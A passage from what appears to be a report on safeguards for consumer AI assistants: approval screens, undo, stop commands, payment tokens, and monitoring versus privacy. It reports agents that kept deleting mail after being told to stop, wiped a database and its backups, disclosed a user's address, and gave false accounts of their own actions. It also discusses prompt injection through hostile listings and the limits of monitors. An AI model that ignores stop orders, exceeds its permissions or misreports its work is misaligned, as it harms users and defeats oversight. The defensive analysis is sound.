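Lu and colleagues also tested a correction called activation capping. If h is the model's activation at some layer, v the axis and τ the lowest acceptable position, the software replaces h with

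h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 4. An activation at position 6 along v doesn't change, because the smaller of 6 − 4 and 0 is 0. An activation at 1.5 moves up by 2.5, to 4. Capping activations across several layers cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a bad character, and it didn't lower the model's scores on the researchers' tests of ability.

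This is promising for a provider, which can see its model's activations, though the evidence comes from older models and simulated users. The provider could also monitor the measurement and require approval for every action while the model is far from its normal position. But capping holds a model to its default character, so it helps only if that default is sound. It would not have helped with the April update, because the default character itself flattered users.

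### Training signals, breaks and age limits

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would test for flattery before each release and let problems with a model's personality block a launch. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that the company would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. These changes are sensible, but a user can be satisfied for years with an assistant that has far more access than it needs.

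For assistants that take actions, providers also need to avoid rewarding the model for obtaining permission. Deleting one reward signal isn't enough, because other rewards can depend on permission. If training rewards finished bookings, and a booking can't finish until the user approves it, the model may learn to word its proposals so that people say yes. Providers could check for this in the trials they already run on small groups of users, by comparing how much access people grant to each version. If a friendlier version obtains more access without completing more useful work, its friendliness is probably leading users to loosen the limits.

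The evidence for breaks is weaker. Heavy use is associated with dependence, but Fang and colleagues' trial can't show that shorter sessions would reduce it. A ban on manipulative goodbyes has better support, and Flourish's record of using none shows that a chatbot can comply. A provider could check compliance in an afternoon by sending its chatbot a few hundred farewells. The equivalent for assistants that contact people first, such as Muse and Dots, would be a limit on messages meant only to restart a conversation.

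Age limits protect a group that most people agree needs protection, but they are an imprecise way to address dependence. OpenAI had introduced age prediction for under-18s in most markets by January 2026, partly to give adults more freedom. Predicting the account holder's age may fail to protect a child who uses a parent's assistant. Dependence is also not mainly a problem of youth. Among the adults in Fang and colleagues' trial, older participants tended to become more dependent.

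### Permission screens in a neutral voice

The most direct remedy is to keep the persona out of the approval request. If the assistant wrote the request, it might say, "I found us the perfect place! Say yes quickly so we don't lose it," and saying no would feel to the parent like refusing a friend. Ordinary software could instead produce a screen that reads "Pay Pier Hotel $1,180. No refund after today." The screen would leave out the persona's name and avatar, give "Refuse" the same prominence as "Allow", and take the amount and recipient from the proposed action. Muse's approval requests already bypass the model, which makes this kind of wording possible.

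The persona can still influence the answer before the neutral screen opens, by praising the hotel for ten minutes or telling the parent to tap "Allow" when the box appears. Software could reduce this influence by blocking new messages from the assistant while the screen is open and preventing it from repeating a refused request for a week. It could also offer lasting permissions, such as access to a bank account, only on a settings page that the assistant can't open or link to. Each measure adds some friction, which matters less for a permission that the parent grants once than for a daily booking.

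Giving an assistant a neutral voice also won't make tired users read what they're approving. In Anthropic's coding study, most testers approved the dangerous command even though no persona was pleading with them to do so.

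## Stopping an assistant and undoing what it did

People approve some harmful actions even when the request is worded plainly, so an assistant also needs ways to limit the damage afterwards. Stopping an assistant prevents further actions but doesn't reverse the ones it has already taken. Undoing an action restores the earlier state, such as when the parent recovers a deleted file from a copy. Compensating for an action means offsetting it with another, such as returning a purchase for a refund.

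Compensation usually doesn't undo every effect of an action. If the assistant tells the school that the children are ill, a second email can correct the mistake, but the school has still read the first one.

The idea of compensation comes from database theory. *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces it to the "saga," a method introduced in 1987 in which software divides a long transaction into steps and pairs each step with another that offsets it. If a later step fails, the software runs the offsetting steps in reverse order. Suppose the assistant books flights, tells the grandparents the dates, and then finds every hotel full. It would write to the grandparents again and then cancel the flights, perhaps for a fee. *Revisable by Design* counts an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if compensation costs too much.

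It also separates the information an agent has from the changes it has made. Software can always delete text from the model's input, but it can only partly reverse changes to the outside world. If a parent rewinds a conversation to a point before the assistant emailed the school, the email is still sent. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes an interface designed to keep users from thinking a rollback undoes everything. Before a rollback, the interface previews the steps it would restore and marks the effects it can't automatically compensate for.

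### Sorting actions by how reversible they are

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of action, each with a default rule. The family trip examples are illustrative.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Default rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Comparing hotels | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the earlier version | Editing the parent's private packing list | Act, then tell the user |
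| R2, compensable | A known further step at a limited cost | Booking a room with free cancellation | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person's help or unlimited effort | Changing who can sign in to the airline account | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Sending passport numbers to a stranger | Never act without approval |

An action belongs in R1 only if the software has a full record of the earlier state, whoever undoes the action already has the right to restore that state, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. The last condition excludes much of what a personal assistant does. Deleting a draft can meet all three conditions, but disclosing an address can't, even if the assistant later deletes the message that contained it.

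Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can call. Of the 203 that change anything, they rated 115 (57%) irreversible. These are draft ratings made with AI help. Sufi reviewed 148 of them, again with AI suggestions, and left only 75 unchanged, rating 67 tools less reversible and six more reversible. The 57% figure may therefore be too low.

The classes describe how far an action can be undone, not how serious the harm is. Any message deliberately sent to an outsider is R4, so a note thanking the hotel gets the same class as the passport scans. Booking a room with free cancellation is arguably R4 too, because it gives the hotel the family's names. Asking users to approve every R4 action would soon tire them, so a provider also needs to judge how much harm each action could do.

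*From Interaction to Impact* (2024) sorts the actions of phone agents by impact and reversibility. Twelve experts who helped refine the categories in workshops concluded that reversibility often depends on time. For instance, some messaging apps let people retract a message for only two minutes, and an order is much easier to cancel before it ships.

The researchers then had 15 people record actions on a simulated phone that they would be uncomfortable leaving to an AI. Trained annotators would have let an AI take 27% of these actions without asking. They wanted to confirm another 49% and to step in themselves for the remaining 24%.

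Pairs of annotators agreed on the overall impact of an action 95% of the time, but on its reversibility only 55.5% of the time. The best of five AI models matched the human ratings of impact in 58% of cases, and one of the five rated clearing an already empty calculator history as having significant impact. Current models would surely do better than these 2024 models. The disagreement among people is harder to fix, because whether someone can reverse an action often depends on a shop's policy or a setting that doesn't appear on the screen.

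### GoEx and the research that followed

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX* that people often find it easier to judge a result than a proposed action. Their software, GoEx, therefore lets a model act first and the user check afterwards. It offers an undo where it can and otherwise limits what the model can reach, which the paper calls damage confinement.

To undo a request to an outside service, GoEx looks up the opposite request in a table. If the table has none, a language model writes one, and GoEx records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues accept that this gives no guarantee, but the model should be wrong at most once about each kind of request. That one error could still leave a family with flights the assistant failed to cancel. Developers can fill in the table themselves and restrict the model to requests with a known opposite.

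Databases allow a stronger method. GoEx can hold a change open until the user accepts it, and cancel it completely if the user refuses, though this slows the database. For email, Patil and colleagues suggest keeping a local copy of each message before deleting it.

GoEx treats a sent email as irreversible, so it relies on damage confinement for email. It searches the user's request for the name of a service and releases only that service's credentials. A request to send a Slack message would not release the user's bank credentials. This is a crude test for a consumer product, since a parent who asks for a week by the sea is unlikely to name the airline, the hotel site and Gmail.

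Few later projects have taken up undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveys 435 works on persistent agents and finds that only 27 offer any rollback. It recommends linking every outside effect to the stored records that led to it. If the parent discovered that the preference for the Pier Hotel was false, the assistant could then list every booking that relied on it.

POLAR, from Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, looks for a way back before the agent acts. It searches a hand-written table for steps that would reverse the proposed action and gives each step a score from 0 to 1. For a step that recovers only part of what the action changed, the score is

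confidence in the table entry × (1 − weight of the loss)

POLAR blocks the action if the lowest score in the sequence is below 0.80. For example, if the confidence is 0.95 and a small cancellation fee has a weight of 0.1, the score is 0.855 and the booking goes ahead. If a larger fee has a weight of 0.3, the score is 0.665 and POLAR blocks the booking.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on airline, retail and telecom tasks. It raised the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. On airline tasks, POLAR helped the four weaker models but lowered the score of the strongest from 0.66 to 0.54. On retail tasks, five of the six models did worse with it. Blocking actions that can't be undone evidently makes a capable assistant less useful, but these scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so POLAR may still have been worth using in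 some of the cases where scores fell.

### Copies, trash folders and files the assistant can't delete

A snapshot is a copy of a file or database that the software saves before changing the original. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that takes one before every deletion, overwrite, settings change or database write, but says that snapshots can't reverse effects outside the system.

Restoring a snapshot can also destroy other people's work. Suppose the assistant ruins the family's packing list on Monday, the other parent adds travel-sickness tablets on Tuesday, and someone restores Sunday's copy on Wednesday. The tablets disappear. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring the whole file erased the later edit every time. A merge that removed only the agent's change worked when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for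 a person to fix.

Deleting an item to a trash folder only moves it, so anyone can restore it until the folder is emptied. The folder protects against an assistant only if the assistant can't empty it. Google offers a Gmail permission that lets software move messages to the trash but not delete them permanently. If an assistant's provider requests this permission, Google enforces that limit.

Claude Cowork's no-deletion setting for folders is stricter than a trash folder, but because it still allows overwriting, it works best alongside snapshots.

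Backups don't help if the same mistake can delete them too. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted a company's database and its backups in a single call. A stop command would not have helped, because that one call did all the damage. The company needed a backup that couldn't be deleted with the agent's credentials, or a hosting service that kept deleted databases for a few days. A family could lose its photographs in the same way if an assistant can delete both the originals and the cloud folder that holds the only copy.

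### A stop command that doesn't depend on the model

When OpenClaw began deleting Summer Yue's inbox, Yue sent it instant messages ordering it to stop, but it kept going. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote, according to Krebs on Security. Yue had to run to the computer where the agent was working. Yan concludes from this that once an agent is acting on its own, a person may intervene too late.

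A stop order typed into the chat is just more text for the model, which may not process it until the current batch of work ends and may not follow it then. A reliable stop command acts on the software around the model, which can block further tool calls, end the running program and revoke the tokens that give access to the user's accounts. The command also has to cancel any actions already scheduled or waiting to run, and the user has to be able to reach it from a phone.

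Users need to be able to stop an agent quickly because software deletes quickly. If an agent deletes five messages a second, a user who needs a minute to reach the computer loses 300 messages, while one who taps a button within five seconds loses 25. A cap of 20 deletions a minute would limit the loss to about 20 messages in either case. Yue would have been best protected by an external stop command to end the deletions and a permission that only allowed moving mail to the trash, which would have kept the messages already removed.

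Stopping an assistant can also cause problems. If the parent stops it after it has paid for the flights but before it has booked the hotel, the family has flights but nowhere to stay. Patil and colleagues suggest letting users require the software to reverse every completed step if any step of a task fails, though this is possible only if every step can be undone. Closing the assistant's browser can also lose a half-written form. When Waghmare and Sufi closed and restored tabs in Chromium, Firefox and Safari, all three browsers lost unsaved text in one common type of editor.

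### Holding an action before it takes effect

The useful time to stop a message is before it is sent. *Cordon* (2026) defines an outside effect as final once the software dispatches it to a service or a person. Until then, cancelling it leaves nothing to undo.

The most cautious approach is to replace the action with a preparatory one. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes safe defaults of this kind, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email, or drafting a payment for approval instead of paying an invoice. The assistant does nearly all the work, but the email or payment doesn't go out until the user returns.

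Delayed sending is a compromise in which the software holds the message for a set time, tells the user, and sends it unless someone cancels. Gmail's "undo send" works this way, although it holds a message for at most 30 seconds. That is long enough for a person who spots a typing error, but far too short for someone who didn't know their assistant was writing to anyone.

*This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that a user named Matt Robb let Muse handle a Facebook Marketplace listing. Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed on a price, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup. The buyer came to the building and waited, and Robb learned of the visit only afterwards, from Muse.

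David Singleton of Meta said the company was looking into the case, and that in similar reports it had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. As of 28 September the cause was unresolved. Robb may have authorised more than he realised, or Muse may have gone beyond what he allowed.

In either case, nothing could undo the disclosure. Muse could have compensated by cancelling the pickup, but the buyer would still have had the address. An approval prompt showing the address and the buyer's name would have been the best protection. A one-hour delay with a notification would also have given Robb a chance to object. Robb later told Muse not to agree to pickups without checking first. Unless Muse's software turned that into a permission rule, it was the same kind of instruction Yue had given OpenClaw.

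### Paying without handing over the card

Payments are easier to reverse than messages because card companies have handled mistakes and fraud for decades. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026, initially for US Pro subscribers using Dots. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) calls it the first wallet that both hides the user's card details from agents and requires a security check for every purchase. A purchase goes through five steps, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026).

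1. The parent adds a card, which is necessary only once.
2. The Dot prepares a purchase, and the parent reviews the items, the total and the card.
3. The parent approves the purchase with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check. This creates a record of what the parent allowed the Dot to buy.
4. The payment network, such as Visa, issues a payment token, which is a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date.
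5. The Dot pays with the token, and the charge goes to the real card.

Dot gets the token only after the fingerprint check, so a hijacked Dot has no token to use until the parent approves. The check is good evidence that the right person was holding the phone, but weaker evidence that they read the screen, since giving a fingerprint takes no more thought than a tap.

The token protects against theft of the card number but does little for a parent who regrets a purchase they approved. The card still protects the user in eligible disputes, such as over a defective item, and the business still decides on returns. A hotel room booked for the wrong dates isn't defective, so the parent would probably depend on the hotel's goodwill.

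*ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that shops' fraud systems may also mistake a legitimate agent purchase for fraud and decline or cancel it. If the family's flight purchase were declined or cancelled after the Dot had booked a non-refundable hotel, they would need to undo the hotel booking even though it had gone as planned.

Muse gets its one-time card numbers from Stripe's Link service, which also guarantees returns without a fee, according to *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse* (Wheatley, 2026). A user can therefore undo an unwanted purchase, such as a pair of beach shoes, at little cost. On returns, this goes further than the protections described for ChatGPT Wallet. The guarantee helps less with travel, because a hotel night can't be returned once it has passed.

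Another OpenAI payment system, described in the company's *Delegated Payment Spec*, caps the amount an assistant can spend, which neither a substitute number nor a return guarantee does. It uses a token that works once, up to a maximum amount and before an expiry date. Such limits will matter more if users stop approving each purchase. OpenAI expects this to happen over time, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026).

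The table summarises where these mechanisms are available.

| Mechanism | Where it exists | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Working on a private copy | Docker's agent sandboxes, in one mode | Effects outside the copied files |
| Trash folder | Gmail and many other mail and file services | Items deleted after the folder empties |
| Access without deletion | Claude Cowork, for files | Overwriting, and all email |
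| Delayed sending | Gmail, for up to 30 seconds; none known in Muse, Dots or Cowork | Mistakes noticed later |
| Limit on payments | Muse, which can restrict a permission to one transaction | A bad purchase within the limit |
| Substitute card number | Muse through Link, Dots through ChatGPT Wallet | Purchases the user regrets |
| Stop control | Pausing a Dot, interrupting Claude Code, disconnecting a service from Muse | Everything already done |

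### When a delay is worth its cost

The formula for the value of an approval prompt also works for a delay. If p is the chance of a mistake, D its cost and c the chance that someone cancels in time, a delay saves p × D × c on average. But waiting has an average cost of w, for instance because the room might sell out. The delay therefore changes the expected loss from p × D to

p × D × (1 − c) + w

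The delay is worthwhile only if p × D × c is more than w. The figures below are invented to show how the balance changes.

| Action and delay | Expected loss without delay | Loss from mistakes that remain | Cost of waiting | Expected loss with delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable $2,000 hotel booking, 1 hour | $20.00 | $14.00 | $3.00 | $17.00 |
| The same booking, 24 hours | $20.00 | $10.00 | $30.00 | $40.00 |
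| Passport details emailed to a hotel, 1 hour | $5.00 | $3.50 | $0.10 | $3.60 |
| Replacement for a cancelled flight, at 2 a.m., 1 hour | $4.00 | $3.80 | $100.00 | $103.80 |

The hotel booking has a 1% chance of being a mistake. The parent catches 30% of mistakes within an hour and 50% within a day. The room has a 2% chance of selling out within an hour and a 20% chance within a day, and the next room costs $150 more. On average, an hour's delay saves a net $3, but a full day's delay loses a net $20. Most of the benefit comes early, when the parent sees the notification, while the risk of losing the room keeps growing.

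A mistake with the passport details is rarer, at one in 1,000, but would do $5,000 of harm. The parent again catches 30% of mistakes within the hour, and it hardly matters to the hotel when the email arrives, so delaying the email is clearly worthwhile.

The replacement flight is the opposite case. The assistant has a 1% chance of booking a wrong seat, which would cost $400, but the sleeping parent would catch only 5% of such mistakes. Waiting carries a 20% chance of losing the last seat, which would cost the family $500. The assistant should book at once, within a spending limit the parent set beforehand.

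A refundable booking lets the family hold the room and check the details after the purchase instead of before. The expected loss from a mistake is $20, so it isn't worth paying more than $20 extra for a refundable rate just to guard against the assistant's mistakes. The family may have other reasons to want one, such as a child who might fall ill.

If the user doesn't respond, an approval prompt leaves the action undone, but a delay lets it go ahead. Prompts are therefore safer for the few actions that could do serious and permanent harm, and delays suit the larger number of actions where a mistake would be annoying and the user may be busy.

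In a product with millions of users, delaying an assistant's actions can protect people who never look at their notifications. Suppose a hostile hotel listing causes 300 assistants to prepare the same email to an attacker, and each user has a 1% chance of noticing and reporting it within an hour. Nearly all of the emails reach the attacker if they are sent immediately. If the provider holds them for an hour, the chance that at least one user reports the email is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The provider could then cancel the emails still waiting, if it can recognise the other copies and act on the report in time.

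## Monitoring assistants in use and its conflict with privacy

Monitoring means observing assistants in use to find attacks, mistakes and misuse. It can catch problems that earlier safeguards missed, but an assistant's activity mostly involves its user's private life, and many users don't want a company watching it. For example, once a provider's software has found one copy of a hostile email, it can cancel the others only by looking at what other customers' assistants are about to send.

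### What there is to watch

A laboratory hardly faces this conflict in monitoring its own staff. When OpenAI's staff use coding agents internally, a monitoring model normally receives the whole conversation, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' output. People review only the interactions that look problematic, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand.

Consumer assistants leave much the same evidence.

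| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between user and assistant | What the user wanted, or an assistant pressing for more access | Anything the assistant does without mentioning it |
| Tool calls and their results | An email to a stranger, or a hostile instruction in a hotel listing | Whether the user wanted the action |
| Network traffic | A connection to an unfamiliar address, or an unusually large upload | Misuse of an approved service |
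| Patterns across accounts | The same odd email leaving 300 accounts | Harm to a single family |

The user sees the messages and usually some record of the assistant's actions. The provider can potentially see everything in the table. A connected service such as Gmail sees only the requests that reach it, and outside researchers generally see only their own accounts.

An automated reviewer or Muse's Sentinel can block an action before it happens, and a monitor can pause the assistant during a task. Afterwards, a record of the assistant's actions helps people find the cause of any damage and repair it, though a leak by a hijacked assistant may look like any other authorised request. Some problems show up only in a sequence of events. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop.

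### What providers look at now

A March 2026 version of OpenAI's privacy policy allows "monitoring any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms", as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Fraud Prevention and Security Monitoring Use*. Users can refuse to let OpenAI train models on their chats, but OpenAI still monitors those chats for safety, according to Çıtak's *OpenAI report reveals it scans chats to stop spies and criminals* (2025). OpenAI used automated tools and human reviewers to disrupt more than 40 malicious networks, so the monitoring has some value.

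OpenAI also says it is developing ways to hide users' data from its own employees. Under the exceptions listed in its *Teen safety freedom and privacy*, automated systems would keep looking for serious misuse, and a person might review the most serious cases, such as a threat to someone's life or a massive cyberattack. An assistant emailing a family's passport numbers to a thief probably wouldn't qualify for human review, so software would have to detect it.

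Sheasha says Muse's safety models look for prompt injection and the most serious kinds of misuse. Meta's policy bars the company from looking inside users' virtual machines, but SiliconANGLE reports that David Singleton of Meta acknowledged to *Wired* that it technically could. For now, Muse users' privacy from Meta therefore depends on the company following its own policy.

### Why most alerts are false

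Suppose customers' assistants take 500 million actions a day and 50 of them are harmful. Suppose also that a monitor catches 80% of the harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others. Claude Code's reviewer has roughly the same catch rate but four times the false alarm rate.

Real alerts: 50 × 0.80 = 40

False alerts: 499,999,950 × 0.001 ≈ 500,000

Only about one alert in 12,500 is real, compared with about one block in six in the earlier example of an automated reviewer. This is because the base rate, the share of actions that are harmful, is one in 10 million here and was one in 1,000 there. To make half the alerts real, the provider would have to cut the false alarm rate to about one in 12.5 million.

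People can't review this many alerts. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take almost 16,700 hours a day, or about 2,100 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. Each reviewer would see a real case about once every ten working weeks and spend the rest of the time reading about the affairs of people whose assistants had done nothing wrong. Anthropic's testers became much less careful after only 50 prompts. Trained reviewers would surely do better, but this job seems very likely to exhaust them.

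Automatic blocking is more practical, and nobody has to read anything. If 2.5 million users account for the 500 million actions, each user would have a harmless action blocked about once every five days. The provider would block 12,500 harmless actions for every harmful one it stopped. If each wrong block causes the user ten cents' worth of trouble, stopping one harmful action costs $1,250. That is well worth paying to prevent the theft of a family's savings, but far too much to prevent a mistaken calendar entry.

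A provider can increase the share of alerts that are real by monitoring a narrower set of actions. Suppose 100,000 of the daily actions send identity documents to a new recipient, and 25 of those are harmful. The same monitor would raise 20 real alerts and about 100 false ones, which a few people could review in an afternoon. Permission rules and egress controls also help, because actions the software never allows don't need monitoring.

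Another remedy is to pass every alert to a second monitor. If the second monitor had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, 32 real alerts and 500 false ones would remain. In practice, an unusual but legitimate email is likely to trigger both monitors, so more false alerts would remain.

### Studying groups of conversations

Aggregate analysis is meant to show how people use a product without anyone reading individual conversations. A model first describes each conversation in a line or two, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software then groups similar descriptions and shows staff only the groups drawn from enough different people's conversations. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in 2024.

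Providers already rely on anonymised data to study their safeguards. Anthropic used such data to compare how new and experienced users supervise Claude Code.

This approach works well for detecting common failures. If an update makes thousands of assistants book the wrong dates, a large group of complaints about dates will appear. It works poorly for the 50 harmful actions, because the minimum group size that protects people's privacy also hides rare events. Lowering the minimum would reveal smaller attacks, but it would also make it easier to identify people, such as the one family at a school that is arranging travel around a rare illness.

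### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing lets software examine the details of customers' interactions while keeping them from OpenAI's staff. OpenAI previewed it on 19 August 2026 for business customers with Zero Data Retention, a promise not to keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. The existing safety checks for these customers judge each interaction separately, so someone who spreads an attack over 20 requests might look harmless in every one.

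1. The customer keeps its content on its own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer controls.
2. Automated software examines related interactions together.
3. If the software finds a risk, it sends OpenAI the category and severity of the problem but none of the content.
4. The customer receives the full alert. It can investigate with its own records and may share content with OpenAI to appeal against a decision.

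OpenAI keeps one exception from its current practice, which is that it retains images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic requires business customers who want its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says that Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wants to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. He adds that any system that detects behaviour over time must keep some record of it somewhere.

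OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical paper in September. It doesn't appear to have announced either by early December, so the system may still be in testing with its first customers. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* reports that the system excludes ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. That leaves out anyone who uses Dots on a personal subscription.

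The first three steps could work for consumers fairly easily, since software can examine a parent's sessions together just as it examines a company's. The last step is harder because families don't have a security team to investigate alerts. A consumer version could show the parent a plain message, such as "Your assistant sent passport details to an address it had never used before." But if most of these messages were false alarms, the parent would soon stop reading them.

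OpenAI would also lose its usual way of separating real alerts from false ones, which is to look at the content. It could still count the alerts. If false alerts occur at random, a daily total of 500,000 will typically vary by about 700, which is enough to hide 40 real ones. An attack that causes many similar alerts at once is much easier to detect. If alerts about passport details jump from their normal 100 an hour to 400, OpenAI can tell that something has gone wrong without reading any emails.

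Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that designs of this general kind give stronger guarantees than a company's policy alone. Tetali also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges. A user who appeals against a false alert may have to give up the privacy the system was protecting.

### Meta's Confidential VM

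Meta plans to give up all access to the user's virtual machine. *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg promised a "fully private mode for personal agents" in August. The planned Muse Confidential VM would encrypt the whole machine, including the user's data and conversations, with a key that only the user holds.

Encrypting stored data is routine, but a computer normally has to decrypt data before working on them, and whoever controls the computer can then read its memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware that keeps a program's memory encrypted even from the operator of the machine. Meta already uses TEEs for AI features in WhatsApp, and its *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes how a phone connects to one.

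1. The server sends the phone a measurement of the software it is running, which works like a fingerprint.
2. The phone checks the measurement against a ledger kept by a third party, so Meta can't quietly substitute software that copies the data.
3. The phone and the protected environment set up a temporary key that Meta doesn't have.
4. The phone encrypts its request, which only the protected environment can decrypt.

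*Meta AI’s Incognito Chat* describes a similar service, which discards each request after answering it. Muse can't do that, because it needs the user's email and stored memories. It also works while the user's phone is off, so the VM presumably has to hold a usable key then. The user would then depend on the hardware and its software for months, rather than for a few seconds as in a private chat.

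The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system before launch and found several vulnerabilities that broke its privacy protections. Meta fixed them all. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) warns that any input left out of the measurement can become a vulnerability. Meta's willingness to let outsiders check such a system is encouraging, but the audit also shows that "not even Meta can access it" is true only if the software works as intended.

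Axios reported at Muse's launch that Meta hoped to release the Confidential VM before the end of the year, but Meta doesn't appear to have done so by early December. The details of the design will determine what Meta can still detect, but the following changes are likely.

| Task | Muse today | Muse with a Confidential VM |
|---|---|---|
| Block a suspicious action automatically | Yes | Yes, if the safety software runs inside the protected environment |
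| Notice many assistants contacting one address | Yes | Probably, since the traffic still has to leave Meta's servers |
| Compare the text of emails across accounts | Technically possible | No, unless the protected software sends out some signal |
| Read the content behind an alert | Technically possible, though policy restricts it | Only if the user shares it |
| Reconstruct an incident afterwards | Technically possible | Only with the user's help |

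An assistant can keep users' data private and still have automatic safeguards. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the AI-risk research institute MIRI, proposes hardware that runs a model only if every request passes through access controls, safety filters and an audit log. The hardware's measurement of the software it runs would let the provider confirm that the filters were running and let the user confirm that nothing else was copying the data.

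The main loss is human follow-up. If Meta's safety software for Muse missed a new kind of hostile hotel listing, Meta could learn of it only from users, hotels or banks. Meta would also find it harder to investigate a customer who used a Confidential VM to run scams. For most families this is probably a reasonable exchange if the action limits are strong, because Meta's staff would not have read most of the alerts anyway.

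### When isolation hides the assistant from a company

Businesses, by contrast, complain that they can't see enough of what assistants do. Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to detect signs of an intrusion. Claude Cowork's virtual machine isolates Claude from the rest of the computer, but it also prevents EDR software from monitoring what Claude does inside it. Anthropic says the software can detect only an opaque process.

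Anthropic's current remedy is to let administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, though it concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A log retrieved in the evening can help a company work out which files an assistant uploaded that morning, but it can't stop the upload.

Muse is harder for an employer to monitor because it runs in Meta's cloud. An employee can install it and connect a work email account without telling anyone. Columbus found no administrator's console in Muse and no way to send its records to a company's security systems. A company that monitors OAuth connections would notice some of the accounts employees link to Muse, but not those linked with an API key, a password-like code for software. Those links appear only in other records, such as the connected service's logs.

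In a test for VentureBeat, Muse wrote a row of data into a Google Sheet in nine seconds, which would leave a security team little time to react. The test used a personal account, so it doesn't show whether a company's controls would have blocked the action.

A company could ask Meta for a live feed of what its employees' assistants do, but many employees would also have connected their private email to those assistants. The feed would then intrude on the privacy of those employees and of the people who write to them, such as a grandmother describing her hospital results. Separate assistants for work and home would avoid most of this problem.

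### What users can see for themselves

Meta says Muse gives people an audit trail of everything it has done and plans to do, and OpenAI promises that people can follow a Dot's work. Such monitoring raises few privacy concerns because users already own the information in these logs.

A log of an assistant's actions is much more reliable than the assistant's own account. When Jason Aten asked Muse what it had done, it gave a false answer. Ordinary software should write the log from the tool calls, and the assistant should be unable to edit it, as Babcock and colleagues required of laboratory containers.

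Few users will read such a log closely. At 200 actions a day, a parent would face 1,400 entries a week, nearly all of them dull. The log should show planned actions more prominently than completed ones, because the parent can still cancel them. A short daily summary of new recipients, payments and deletions would also help, as long as ordinary software compiled it. But even a careful reader would see nothing odd about a visit to a hostile hotel page. The reader would need to know what the assistant read on that page to understand why it later recommended the Pier Hotel.

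### Bug bounties and duties to report

Outsiders can use their own accounts to look for flaws, and bug bounties pay them to report what they find. Meta ran a private bounty programme while building Muse and opened the programme to everyone at launch.

Bounties work well for finding flaws that a researcher can reproduce, but they are less useful for everyday overreach, such as an assistant that occasionally gives a seller's address to a buyer without checking. A person who reports one such case may be unable to reproduce it, and it may not count as a security flaw.

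They also don't guarantee that the public hears about a flaw. The virtual machine escapes that Meta's engineers rushed to fix before launch were serious enough to reach Zuckerberg, but customers learned of them only in October, when Koebler published details from internal posts. Keeping a flaw secret until the repair is ready makes sense, since publicity helps attackers. Silence is harder to justify afterwards, when users are deciding whether to connect their email.

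Formal reporting duties mostly concern far larger disasters. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI links to Californian and European rules, includes a process for critical safety incidents, from detection to external reporting. Automated monitoring, an employee or a user can flag an incident. But according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework defines systemic risk as a single incident that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

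If a flaw in an assistant cost 10,000 families $4,000 each, the total would be $40 million, or 4% of the $1 billion threshold. That threshold isn't necessarily the legal test for every report, but the framework is clearly not meant for everyday failures. Data breach laws in many places also require companies to tell people when someone steals their personal data, but they may not cover an assistant that books the wrong hotel or sends an email its user had technically permitted.

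### Whether outsiders can tell how often assistants fail

Outsiders have shown that particular failures happen, but they can't at present measure how often. Claroc found the exposed Muse chats, Patrick Wardle found the flaw in the Mac app, and Michael and Roesner found a Claude approval setting that didn't work as labelled. These cases were found because someone went looking or complained, so they are weak evidence of how common failures are. A popular product also attracts more researchers and complaints, which can make it look worse than a rival that nobody has examined.

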